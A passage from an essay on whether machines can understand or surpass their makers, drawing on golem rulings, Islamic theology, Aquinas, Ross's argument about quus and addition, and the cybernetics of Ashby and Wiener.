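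Rosenfeld turned to the golem. Tzevi Ashkenazi, a rabbi known as Hakham Tzevi who died in 1718, had asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not, because Zeira had destroyed Rava's golem and would not have done so if that were murder. Tzevi's son, Jacob Emden, added that the golem had no intelligence and was "no more than an animal in human shape", running errands like a trained dog. Nearly all the other authorities Rosenfeld cites also mention its lack of intelligence. None of them argues that it could not be human because it had no human parents, although they were looking for extra reasons to exclude it. Rosenfeld inferred that a golem able to converse with Zeira might well have counted as human. He left open whether anyone could make one, and advised his readers to wait and see what AI research achieved.

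The inference is clever but weak. These rabbis were explaining why a mute creature could not join a prayer quorum, and its stupidity was the most convenient reason. They did not have to decide about an intelligent one. Legal humanity is also distinct from reason. A newborn is fully human in Jewish law but cannot yet reason, so a court could in principle recognise a machine as human even if it understood nothing, or refuse to recognise one that did understand.

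Scholars also disagree about what Hakham Tzevi meant when he remarked that the biblical death penalty for murder might apply only when the victim grew inside a human being. Rosenfeld treats this as a point about punishment alone. Yosie Levine, a New York rabbi and the author of a recent study of Hakham Tzevi, is quoted in the Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans*. He takes the ruling to mean that no golem "or any other artificial life form" is a human life unless it comes from a human womb, and he observes that the ruling now informs debates about robots, clones and AI. If Levine is right, a machine could not gain human status by becoming more intelligent. The ruling would still not settle whether a machine could understand, because the womb requirement concerns where a creature comes from.

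Israel's patent commissioner refused an application made on behalf of an AI system, agreeing with Michael Vigoda, an expert in Jewish law who had examined the status of AI in Jewish sources. The essay *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* reports the case and also discusses the golem and the dybbuk, a wandering spirit that possesses a living person. It advises embracing the new technology and setting limits on it. Like Scholem's, this advice is about control, and people could follow it equally well whether they think machines understand or never will.

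Almost nothing in the golem texts supports the enhancement claim. Isaac of Acre and *The Bahir* hold that people can rise far above their ordinary powers, but through purity and study rather than any device.

### Spirit and intellect in Islam

Idel suspects that the warning in the Jeremiah story draws on an Arabic source, the *Nabataean Agriculture*, which Ibn Wahshiyya produced in Iraq around the tenth century. In it, an ancient sorcerer makes a man with perfect limbs who opens and closes his eyes and lasts a year without food, but cannot talk or think. The king forbids the sorcerer to make another, in case the common people lose their faith. Muslims could thus read a story much like Rava's, in which the maker reached the same limit.

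Qur'an 17:85 is a more authoritative text on the subject. In it, people ask Muhammad about the spirit, and God tells him to answer that it belongs to his Lord's command and that they have received only a little knowledge. Commentators have disagreed about whether this spirit is the human soul, an angel or revelation itself. A reader who takes it to be the human soul has good grounds for saying that engineers cannot supply one. But because God also tells people that they know little about the matter, the verse is awkward support for anyone who is certain about what God will or won't join to a machine.

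Muslim writers discuss reason mostly under the name *ʿaql*, usually translated as "intellect". The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) devotes the last chapter of the first book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences* to it. He observes that people use the word for the inborn capacity that separates human beings from animals, the knowledge of obvious truths (for example, that two is more than one), the lessons of experience, and the self-command of someone who foresees the results of his actions. He treats the inborn capacity as the root of the rest, and borrows an older description of it as something like a light that God casts into the heart.

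Al-Ghazali also argues that intellect is a real capacity, against anyone who says that people differ from donkeys only because God regularly creates knowledge in people. He replies that a donkey would then differ from a stone only because God regularly creates movements in the donkey. We say that the donkey is alive, and we should likewise say that a person has intellect. Faced with a machine that gives correct answers, he would ask whether it has this capacity or whether the answers merely occur in it.

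In his book on legal theory, al-Ghazali makes intellect the condition of moral duty. God's commands can only bind someone who understands that he is being addressed, so they do not bind animals, lifeless things, infants or the insane. As an Ashʿari, al-Ghazali held that duties come from revelation, not from reason alone, whereas the Muʿtazili school held that reason can recognise some of them unaided. On either view, a believer who calls a machine intelligent in the full sense of *ʿaql* has to ask whether God holds it to account. Hardly anyone thinks that God will judge a chatbot, which gives Muslims a motive for the possession claim that has little to do with how well the chatbot performs.

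In the *Incoherence of the Philosophers*, al-Ghazali says that God could move a dead man's hand so that it wrote orderly prose. The writing would then be evidence of God's knowledge, not the dead man's. By the same reasoning, a reader can take a chatbot's good essay as evidence of knowledge in the people whose writing it was trained on, and not in the chatbot. Al-Ghazali's argument therefore does not require him to deny that a mindless machine could write well, and it does not support the claim that machines cannot perform as well as people.

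He also says that God could not create knowledge in a lifeless thing, but only because "lifeless" means not perceiving anything, so a thing to which God gave knowledge would no longer be lifeless. Turing, who appealed to God's omnipotence, could have accepted this answer, since it does not stop God from making a computer that understands.

Avicenna, the Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, gave a detailed account of how human beings come to have concepts. A child has the potential to understand what a triangle is before she understands it. Avicenna reasoned that nothing passes from potential to actual without a cause that is already actual. He concluded that this cause must be a mind that always has all the concepts, and he called it the active intellect. In his account, it is the lowest in a series of immaterial minds that flow from God. He compared it to the sun, which makes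 colours visible and turns the eye's potential to see into actual sight. Looking at several drawn triangles and thinking about them prepares the child to receive the concept from the active intellect, but the drawings do not themselves turn into the concept. Modern scholars dispute how much the child's own mind contributes in Avicenna's account.

If Avicenna was right, a computer that sorts millions of triangles correctly has images of triangles but not the concept of one, because only an immaterial soul can receive a universal concept. His view is the strongest support for the possession claim in classical Islam, but it rests on an argument about matter that al-Ghazali attacked as unproved.

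Avicenna's account of where souls come from is less restrictive than his account of concepts. He held that when a body becomes fit for a human soul, the immaterial causes above it necessarily supply one. He even allowed that after a catastrophe such as a great flood, human beings might arise without parents, from the right mixture of elements. So a human soul does not require human ancestry, and God does not decide case by case who receives one. Brian Cutter similarly proposes that a system gets a soul whenever it is fit to receive one, but Avicenna would have disagreed about what makes a thing fit. He thought a rational soul needs a very finely balanced mixture of the elements, such as living flesh has. He also denied that alchemists could turn one metal into another, however good their imitations, so he would presumably have regarded a machine of metal and silicon as an imitation too.

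Many theologians rejected Avicenna's account. In the classical period, most practitioners of *kalām*, or Islamic theology, did not believe in an immaterial soul. They thought the world consists of atoms in which God creates qualities such as life and knowledge. ʿAbd al-Jabbar, a leading Muʿtazili of the early eleventh century, identified the human being with the living body and intellect with a certain body of knowledge. His school held that life and knowledge require atoms arranged in a suitable structure, while the Ashʿaris held that God could create them in a single atom. These theologians would have rejected the objection's opening premise, that understanding is the act of an immaterial soul. They would still have said that only God confers reason, but the Ashʿaris could not have pointed to anything about a computer that would make it unsuitable to receive it.

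### Muslim scholars on machine intelligence

Contemporary Muslim thinkers have inherited both views. Seyyed Hossein Nasr, an Iranian-born philosopher who has taught for decades in the United States, is much closer to Avicenna. *Seyyed Hossein Nasr* (Faruque, 2023) describes his work as grounded in Islamic tradition and highly critical of modernism. Its leading idea is the perennial philosophy, the belief that the great religions share one underlying truth. In *Knowledge and the Sacred* (1981), Nasr distinguishes the intellect, which knows sacred truth directly because it is a ray of the divine, from reason, which works step by step and is only the intellect's reflection in the mind. He thinks modern people went wrong by cutting reason off from the intellect.

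If that is what intellect is, no machine can have it, and better reasoning would not bring a machine closer to having it. Nasr's distinction resembles the one Aquinas made, but Nasr gives the intellect a higher role, and a critic who doesn't share his view of religious knowledge will find little in it to argue with. Under this distinction, machines could still surpass people at the step-by-step reasoning that Nasr ranks lower.

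*The Clash of Artificial and Natural Intelligences* applies a similar idea directly to AI. It notes that Islamic tradition uses *ʿaql* for the intelligence of angels as well as people, apparently because both are a kind of incorporeal light. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, is defined as something people create by programming machines to simulate human thinking. On these definitions, the two differ in nature. But this conclusion depends entirely on the definitions, and the Muslim theologian ʿAbd al-Jabbar would have refused to call intellect an incorporeal light.

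*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), from the American University of Sharjah, takes a more open approach that starts from this disagreement among theologians and treats AI as a reason to revive old debates about reasoning, creativity and agency. It compares what the Muʿtazilis, the Ashʿaris and the Maturidis, a third major school of *kalām*, taught about reason, God's creation and human action, with some emphasis on Muʿtazili principles. The choice of school affects how a theologian approaches AI. A Muʿtazili, who believes that people really produce their own acts, has to ask whether a machine could do the same. An Ashʿari, who believes that God creates every act, including a person's thoughts, needs some other way to explain why a thought God creates in a person belongs to that person, while the same answer created in a machine would not belong to the machine.

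## Whether understanding can be a physical process

Avicenna and Aquinas both held that people do not understand by means of any bodily organ. The objection depends on this claim, because if some arrangement of matter can understand, an engineer might find it. Aquinas argues for it in question 75 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, and his followers still defend a version of it with examples from modern logic.

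### Knowing what a stone is

One of Aquinas's arguments starts from the premise that people can come to know bodies of every kind through the intellect. He says that if a knower already had the nature of some body, that nature would interfere with its knowledge of other bodies. For example, when a fever leaves a bitter humour on a sick man's tongue, even sweet things taste bitter to him, and liquid in a coloured glass seems to have the colour of the glass. Aquinas infers that the intellect could not know all bodies if it were a body or used an organ, as sight uses the eye.

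The comparison works for organs that detect a quality by taking it on. Aquinas thought all knowledge worked this way, because he held that to know a thing is to receive its form. Someone who doesn't share that theory can point out that a steel camera can photograph steel.

Aquinas's other argument is about universals. The senses perceive only particular stones, but the intellect also knows what a stone is, and that knowledge applies to every stone. He holds that the way a form is received depends on the nature of the thing receiving it, and that matter makes forms individual. A bodily organ could therefore receive only the form of a particular stone. Since the intellect knows a stone "absolutely as a stone", he concludes that the intellect has no matter in it.

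In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), the American philosopher Edward Feser restates this with an imaginary discovery in neuroscience. He imagines that whenever people thought about circles, the active neurons formed a ring. The ring would have one size and one position, and it would not be perfectly round, so its shape alone would not make it represent circles rather than ovals or thousand-sided polygons. The concept of a circle, however, fits every circle exactly. Similarly, hardly anyone can picture 5,000,000 trees differently from 4,999,999, yet everyone understands the difference.

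Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, argues that Aquinas confuses what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. A person can think about a red sports car without having a red thought. Likewise, a particular material brain might be able to think about universal natures. Feser replies that Aquinas is talking about the thought itself. A geometer's thought about circles applies to all of them, and Feser says nothing material could do that.

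But the printed word "circle" also applies to every circle, and it is only a small patch of ink. Feser answers that the word does so by convention, and that people needed the concept before they could agree on a word for it. That seems right for printed words, but it leaves open whether a brain state could mean something without anyone agreeing that it should. On this question Feser relies mainly on an argument by James Ross.

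### Adding and quadding

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued as follows:

1. Formal thinking, such as arithmetic and logic, is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

A process is determinate, in the sense used here, if there is a fact about which of several possible functions it carries out, or which of several possible meanings it has. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, warns that this sense has nothing to do with free will or quantum physics.

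Ross supports the first premise with the example of squaring a number. A person who squares four, and doesn't just happen to write down sixteen, does something that would give the right result for any number. She might run out of paper or make a slip with a longer number, but her limits don't change what squaring is. The same holds for *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. If nothing settled whether she was using this rule or another that occasionally fails, her reasoning would not be valid.

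Ross supports the second premise by adapting an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke defined a function called "quus", where x quus y equals x plus y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone who has never dealt with a number as large as 57 has to work out 68 + 57. She says 125, but quus would give 5. A sceptic asks how she knows that she used to mean addition, not quus, by "plus". All her past answers fit both functions, because the two give the same results for numbers below 57. She can't settle it by recalling that she once thought "I mean plus, not quus", since the sceptic will ask what she meant by that. Most people have added numbers above 57, but everyone has some largest number so far, and the sceptic can move the threshold beyond it.

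The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by "plus". Kripke adds that even an omniscient God could not determine this from what he knows of someone's past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke found this reasoning in Wittgenstein and presented it without endorsing it.

Ross thinks the sceptic would be right if physical facts were the only facts. A calculator's gears or circuits don't rule out that it computes a function that differs from addition only after the calculator has worn out. One of his examples matches addition for 10<sup>40</sup> years and then gives an answer one too high. Running the machine for longer doesn't help, just as adding more dots to a graph never leaves only one curve through them all. Ross concludes that because nothing settles which function the machine performs, it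 performs none of them. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. He holds that people really do add, so their adding can't be a physical process.

Someone might retreat to saying that people don't really add either. Ross calls the consequences of this "astronomical", and Feser explains why. To deny that people ever add, someone must have a definite idea of adding. And if nobody ever reasons by a valid rule, nobody has a valid argument for the denial. This is a good reply to philosophers who say that no thought has definite content, and Feser includes Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine among them.

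Some philosophers try to accept the sceptic's conclusion. On a view that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, to say that someone means addition is only to say that she uses "plus" in a way her community accepts. For Quine, it is to say that her answers don't strike other people as bizarre. Feser answers that beginners in logic find many valid arguments bizarre, such as one that uses *modus ponens* to infer from a green sky that water is flammable, and accept invalid ones, such as inferring from wet streets that it is raining. The sceptic can also question what people's reactions, such as nodding, mean.

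The physicist Robert Oerter objected, in an online exchange that Feser (2013) continued on his blog, that Ross's reasoning applies to a person doing sums as much as to a machine. A person's answers do fit quaddition as well as a calculator's do. But Ross bases his first premise on what people must already be able to think in order to doubt it, not on their answers. A naturalist does better to grant that people add and argue that something physical makes this so.

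### What might fix the function

One candidate for what settles the meaning of a person's words is her dispositions. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a child may be disposed to say 125 before anyone asks her for 68 + 57. The sceptic leaves out this disposition when he looks only at her past answers. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, agrees that neither past use nor private feelings can settle what a word means, but considers Kripke's rejection of dispositions much more controversial.

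The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists finitude and systematic errors among Kripke's reasons for denying that a child's dispositions determine whether she means addition. She would die before finishing a long enough sum, so her dispositions don't cover every case. If she always forgets to carry, her dispositions fit some other function perfectly, but we want to say that she is adding badly. Kripke also objected that her dispositions show only what she will say, whereas meaning addition has to do with what she ought to say.

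A defender of dispositions can answer the point about finitude by idealising, as scientists do when they treat gas molecules as having no size. What the child means then depends on what she would say if she had unlimited time and memory. Kripke thought nobody could know what such a creature would say. The defender also cannot stipulate that she would still mean addition by "plus", since that is what he has to explain.

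To work out 68 + 57, the child adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12. The same steps work for numbers of any length. A quadder would need a further step that compares each number with 57, and an investigator could in principle find out whether a brain or a calculator contains anything that performs it. Mechanistic accounts of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has done much to develop, generalise this idea. On these accounts, a system computes when it has parts whose function is to turn some physical states into others according to a rule, whatever anyone takes the states to stand for.

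Peter Dillard's *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) had raised a related point against Ross. As Feser reports it, Dillard observed that an and-gate, a circuit that gives a positive output only when both inputs are positive, really does differ from an or-gate, which needs just one. Feser replies that a circuit behaving like an and-gate might be a broken gate of another kind, and that only the designer's intentions determine which kind it is. He could have added that a working circuit can count as either. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The circuit is an and-gate if high stands for "true", but an or-gate if high stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

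The relabelling isn't a problem for the mechanistic account, because the rule about voltages stays the same. Breakdowns are harder to explain. To call a part broken, we have to say what its job was, and in a machine that depends on the designer. Naturalists believe nobody designed the brain, so on their view its parts must have got their jobs in some other way.

Teleological theories explain what a mental state is about at least partly by biological functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because that is what hearts evolved to do. Similarly, a state in a dog's brain might have the function of tracking meat, and would go wrong if something else set it off.

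Feser answers with an example from Hilary Putnam. Fresh meat, canned meat, and a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same would all satisfy the dog and nourish it, so nothing in its evolution makes the brain state about meat in particular. Many naturalists admit the difficulty, which PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* lists as the main objection to such theories. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that no available naturalistic account picks out content as precise as people assume their thoughts have. Karl Bergman, a philosopher at Uppsala University, suggests accepting that some representations are indeterminate, much as some words are vague, and argues that beliefs need not be indeterminate as a result. A naturalist who wants to answer Ross needs Bergman to be right about beliefs, because an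 indeterminate grasp of *modus ponens* would undermine logical reasoning in a way that a dog's indeterminate idea of meat does not.

Evolution alone is unlikely to explain the difference between adding and quadding, since no ancestor's survival depended on it. A naturalist would probably say that evolution gave people a general ability to learn procedures and correct their mistakes, and that the procedures account for the difference. Naturalists have not agreed on the details, but that is weak evidence for Ross's claim that no such account could ever succeed.

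His second premise may also prove too much. Ross says that even a falling body fits some rival function as well as it fits the law of free fall. Dillard (2014), in *Ross revisited*, extends the point to cell division with "schmitosis", a hypothetical process in which chromosomes copy exactly as in ordinary mitosis for an enormous number of divisions, and only then come out entirely different. Every division so far fits both patterns. Hardly anyone would conclude that there's no fact about which process a cell is undergoing, or that cells divide by immaterial means.

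Feser is willing to accept this, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that it undermines Ross's argument, because thoughts have meaning and cell division doesn't. But if nature can settle whether a cell is dividing by mitosis or schmitosis, then physical facts can decide between two patterns that agree in every actual case, which Ross had said they never could. It might then also be a definite fact that a calculator adds, even though it doesn't know what a number is. Feser's version of the argument needs only the narrower claim that physical facts can't determine what something means. That claim is more plausible, but naturalists are still trying to refute it.

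An immaterial state may not do any better. Kripke doubted that a finite state of mind of any kind could be immune to a quus-like reading. Feser answers with a scholastic distinction. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a cloud of particles, so someone can know all about the particles and miss the meaning. A concept, he says, is nothing over and above its meaning, so there is nothing else to know about it that could leave the meaning open. If he is right, the sceptic's question does not arise, but he has not explained how a mind comes to have a concept. Feser accepts that some mystery remains and thinks it better than incoherence.

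### Five powers of the soul

Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, applies arguments of this kind to chatbots. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) lists five powers that he expects to remain beyond large language models and probably beyond any physical system that learns, including the brain. They are insight into truth, "meta-insight" into one's own activity, free will, access to necessary relations between concepts, and creativity that does more than recombine old material.

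Menuge uses "insight" to mean understanding why something is true. A model trained on good reasoning will learn *modus ponens*, but the same method would teach it a fallacy just as readily if the training examples were bad. He compares the model to someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. A student who has followed the proof of the rule will keep it through months of exposure to fallacies, whereas retraining would make the model abandon it. But this comparison is uneven, because retraining changes the model's internal settings, which is closer to altering the student's brain than to arguing with her.

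He also argues that a system that learns from examples can discover that a rule has worked so far, but not that it must hold. The student knows it must hold because she has followed a proof covering infinitely many cases. But a computer can check such a proof line by line, without sampling any cases. Menuge would presumably say that the computer doesn't grasp what the proof establishes, which would make the dispute about meaning again.

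Menuge's evidence for free will comes from patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught them to refocus on another activity when an urge came, and their brains showed detectable changes within ten weeks. Menuge attributes these changes to the patients' willpower, which he takes to be an active power of an immaterial soul. A naturalist would say that one system in the brain learned to regulate another, and the result fits both accounts.

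Infinite loops allow a more exact test. A colleague of Menuge's once put two entries in a book's index, "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers notice the trick and stop. Menuge says a looping program normally continues until something outside it intervenes, because it cannot become aware of what it is doing.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applies this checker to its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about it. Menuge cites this result but sensibly doesn't rely on it, since people cannot always recognise loops either. Before the 1990s, no mathematician knew whether a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would run for ever. Turing's result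 also allows for programs that catch many loops, for example by noticing that a variable that should be changing has stayed the same.

His argument therefore depends on a claim about identity. He says that if engineers add a loop-detector to a machine, they have made a different machine, which cannot detect its own loops, and so on without end, whereas a person needs no extra part to notice that she is reasoning in circles. But engineers can build in the detector from the start, and it will catch some of the machine's loops and miss others, much as people do. It is also unclear why new software would make a computer a different machine if a child who learns to spot circular reasoning remains the same child.

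Menuge's example also compares an index, which a person reads, with a program, which makes a computer run. A chatbot given the two index entries is in the reader's position, and nothing compels it to follow them back and forth forever. A looping program should instead be compared to a loop in the reader's own brain, and Menuge's patients show how hard such loops can be to escape.

He takes the point about identity from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that a machine works like a formal system, so for any machine there is a truth that we can see but it can't prove. The standard rebuttal, which Putnam had given to an earlier version of the argument, is that Gödel showed only that the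 sentence is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that conditional too. To assert the sentence itself, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

Ross concludes that thinking can't be *wholly* physical, though he allows that it may have a physical medium. His argument doesn't involve God, so a philosopher could accept it and suppose that immaterial thought arises by some law of nature wherever matter is organised in the right way, perhaps in computers too. Aquinas rules this out by arguing that whatever acts without the body must be able to exist without it, and that God must therefore create it.

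Ross's argument also applies to neurons as much as to silicon. If physical processes can't add, then a brain can't either, and people can add only because they have something besides a brain. A machine's circuits therefore can't give it reason, but the machine might still receive whatever people have, as Turing suggested when he wrote of souls. To rule that out, a believer must also argue that an artifact can't have a soul. With that addition, Ross's reasoning supports the possession claim better than anything else in the objection.

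Ross's argument doesn't support the performance claim. He grants that machines get the results people do, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", and compares them to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. His argument needs this concession, because quaddition is a threat only because its answers match those of addition in every case anyone has checked. A machine could therefore fail to add without ever giving a wrong answer.

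Menuge likewise accepts that language models produce work that would take intelligence if people did it unaided. Unlike Ross, he doubts that AI could make creative leaps like Einstein's use of curved space or Gödel's device for letting arithmetic describe its own proofs. He also conjectures that a system given only what people get through their senses could never invent a coherent world with different laws. These predictions concern output, so machines' results in mathematics and science can test them. Menuge could still deny that a successful machine understood anything, and a naturalist could attribute a machine's failure to inadequate engineering.

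## Whether a maker can make something greater than itself

A machine might give better answers than people do even if no machine understands anything. Some believers rule this out with an older argument that doesn't depend on any theory of understanding. They hold that nothing can be greater than its maker, so a machine that people design cannot think better than people do. The Maharal of Prague went further and denied that a man could make even his equal.

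### Formal and eminent causes

Aquinas relies on a principle of this kind in *Whether the perfections of all things are in God?*, an article in question 4 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*. To show that God lacks no perfection found in creatures, he starts from the premise that whatever perfection an effect has must already be in its cause. A father has human nature in the same way as his child, and philosophers say that he contains it formally. The sun, Aquinas thought, produces many things on earth that are unlike it, so it must contain their perfections in some higher way, or eminently.

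The teaching notes *Lecture Supplement on Descartes* borrow an illustration from the scholar Jean-Marie Beyssade, who asks who can give a beggar three coins. A poor man can if he has three coins in his purse, in which case he has them formally. A rich banker can too, because he has far more than that in his account, and so he has them eminently.

Aquinas argues that an effect cannot be nobler than its cause, because a thing acts only by means of what it actually is. A cold stone, for example, cannot warm a pan. An effect can still fall short of its cause, since the material may resist.

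René Descartes used the principle in his Third Meditation (1641). He held that an effect can never have more reality than its "efficient and total cause", because it has nowhere else to get its reality. An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about. Descartes applied this to ideas as well as to stones and heat, and concluded that his idea of an infinite being must have come from an infinite being.

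The Dutch theologian Caterus objected that a mere idea needs no cause. In his reply, which *From Objection I (Caterus)* reproduces, Descartes argued that if someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we can fairly ask where the intricacy came from. The person may have seen such a machine before, know a lot of mechanics, or have a mind subtle enough to invent it.

A believer can use the principle that nothing can give what it doesn't have to argue that a machine can't be more intelligent than its designer. Intelligence is a perfection, and Aquinas ranks intelligent things above merely living ones. If a machine thought better than its designer, its extra intelligence would have come from nowhere. The same argument also supports the strong reading of the claim that rearranging matter never yields anything of a new kind.

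Anyone who holds that a maker cannot make something greater than itself has to say which kinds of superiority count. A crane can lift more than its builders, and nobody thinks this refutes Aquinas. Descartes recognised only a few grades of reality. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its own properties, such as its shape. A clever person and a dull one are both finite substances, so they rank equally. Descartes's principle therefore does not rule out a dull father having a brilliant daughter or building a brilliant machine.

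The principle is also a poor argument for the possession claim. Under it, a cause cannot give what it lacks, but engineers have reason, and they seem better placed than lifeless matter to produce another reasoning thing. To deny that they could, a believer has to add that engineers work only on matter and that nothing done to matter can produce understanding, which is the disputed premise about immateriality. Taken alone, the principle would rule out at most a machine with some power that is above reason in the way reason is above sensation, which is the possibility Cutter raised for machine souls.

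### The total cause

Descartes's principle concerns an effect's total cause. His follower Pierre-Sylvain Régis likewise held that an effect can have no more perfection than it received from its total cause, in a passage that Adriaenssen (2015) quotes. A designer is only part of a machine's total cause, which also includes the people who made its chips and worked out its mathematics, and the electricity that runs it. A chatbot's total cause includes the writing of millions of people, none of whom knows everything the others wrote.

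Followers of Aquinas have a further difficulty, because they believe that God is the first cause of everything and contains every perfection. On their view, the total cause of any machine includes a cause of unlimited perfection, so they can't use the principle to show that any machine would be too intelligent to exist.

Aquinas reasoned in much this way about animals that he believed came from decaying matter, without parents, under the influence of the sun and stars. He held that the heavenly bodies were not alive, but that each could pass on life because it acted as the instrument of a living spiritual being that moved it. An engineer might be God's instrument in the same sense. A believer may have other grounds for thinking that God would not use engineers like this, but this doesn't follow from the causal principle.

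"Eminently" is also hard to define. If the sun contains a plant eminently only in the sense that it can help to produce one, then the principle means only that causes can produce what they produce. For the principle to rule anything out, its defenders need a way to determine how much a cause contains before seeing the effect. In the twentieth century, information theory seemed to offer one, because it measures information in bits.

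### Ashby's amplifier

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1952 he published the paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings, connects his question with religion. The argument from design for God's existence assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby concluded that it can, if its designer lets it use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person who built it together with the environment it learned from, which is close to what Descartes meant by a total cause.

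According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a computer will play a game no better than its programmer if he lists all the good moves himself. It can overtake him if he instead has it examine more moves than he could, remember what worked and decide faster.

Ashby explained how such a machine might work in a 1956 paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which the same chapter reprints. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A doodling child might write the true thirteen-symbol equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. With fifty signs available for each place, there are 50<sup>13</sup>, or about 2<sup>73</sup>, strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if we coded the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, each cubic centimetre of air would spell out the equation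 more than a hundred thousand times a second. It would spell out every false equation of that length just as often. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can do no more than its designer, because the designer chooses how it selects. He suggested that a medieval engineer might similarly have argued that no machine can deliver more work than a man puts into it. Energy is conserved, yet one stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the larger energy in the coal.

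Ashby thought selection could be amplified in the same way. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only Brown and Green makes a one-bit choice when he picks Green. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, so the employer's one-bit choice leads to a selection of 15.6 bits (2<sup>15.6</sup> is about 50,000).

Ashby had also built a device, the homeostat, that selected among settings he had not examined. It had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles would not settle in the middle, the device switched to another combination of settings. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers.

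The secretary has to look the number up, and without the directory she would be guessing. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that selection better than chance is possible only "as a consequence of information received and processed". He thought this limit applied to people as much as to computers, and that within it we can make machines as intelligent as we please. So he agreed with the scholastics that nothing comes from nothing, but not that everything has to come from the designer.

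A machine that tried every possibility in turn would usually take far too long. Ashby estimated that finding the best next two moves for each side in a chess position this way, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. He hoped that most practical problems could be solved in parts. If a problem has a thousand settings with a hundred values each, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, far too many to try. If each setting can be tested separately, there are only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one a second. Whether a problem can be split this way depends on the problem, so a general principle about makers can't settle it.

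### Wiener and the checkers program

While Ashby was writing, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was working on a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener used the program in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) to discuss the relation between a creator and his creature.

Wiener explained that a program of this type gives each legal move a weighted score, based on factors such as how many pieces it would have left, its freedom to move and the squares it would control, and plays the move with the highest score. A program with fixed weights would play rigidly, and an opponent who found its weakness could exploit it forever. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights, for example from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, to favour the features that appeared in games it won.

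After a day or so of practice, Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with more instruction and practice he managed to beat it again. Wiener admitted that, in a sense, the designer had built all the program's intelligence into it. But Samuel had not foreseen its new habits. If he had, Wiener pointed out, he should have had no trouble winning.

The checkers program is modest evidence about machines in general, since one amateur lost for a while at one game, to a program whose basic ideas about good play came from people. But the claim that a maker can never be outdone by what he makes is universal, so one case refutes it, unless its defenders say that skill at checkers doesn't count.

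A maker can still have power over a machine that surpasses the maker in skill. In *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, a passage first published in February 1950, Scientific American acknowledged that a chess program might well defeat its designer, but added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily make it play worse.

Wiener connected this with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil contends with God for human souls. According to orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, God made the Devil. Wiener asked whether any creator can play a significant game with his own creature. *God and Gamesmanship* (Struckmeyer, 1971) takes a significant game to be one with an objective measure of how well the players do, and with real gains and losses.

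In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based on a 1959 lecture, Wiener noted that chess and checkers are interesting because, unlike with tic-tac-toe, we have no complete theory of them. An omniscient God would know the complete theory of chess, so the game would be as trivial to him as tic-tac-toe is to us. Wiener concluded that if the conflict with the Devil is real, then God is less than absolutely omnipotent and might lose.

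Most believers will reject that conclusion, and they don't need it to make sense of the conflict. Struckmeyer suggests that if God lost, this would presumably include having some of his wishes frustrated, such as the wish that everyone repent. But someone can frustrate another's wishes without being his superior, as toddlers do with their parents.

Comparing human makers to God weakens the argument against machines. A creature cannot outwit God because God knows everything, and this would be true even of a creature God had not made. Samuel did not know everything about checkers, so his program could outplay him even though he had made it. Anyone who argues that we must be superior to our machines because God is superior to his creatures has to assume that we also know everything, which Christians, Jews and Muslims all deny.

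### Conservation of information

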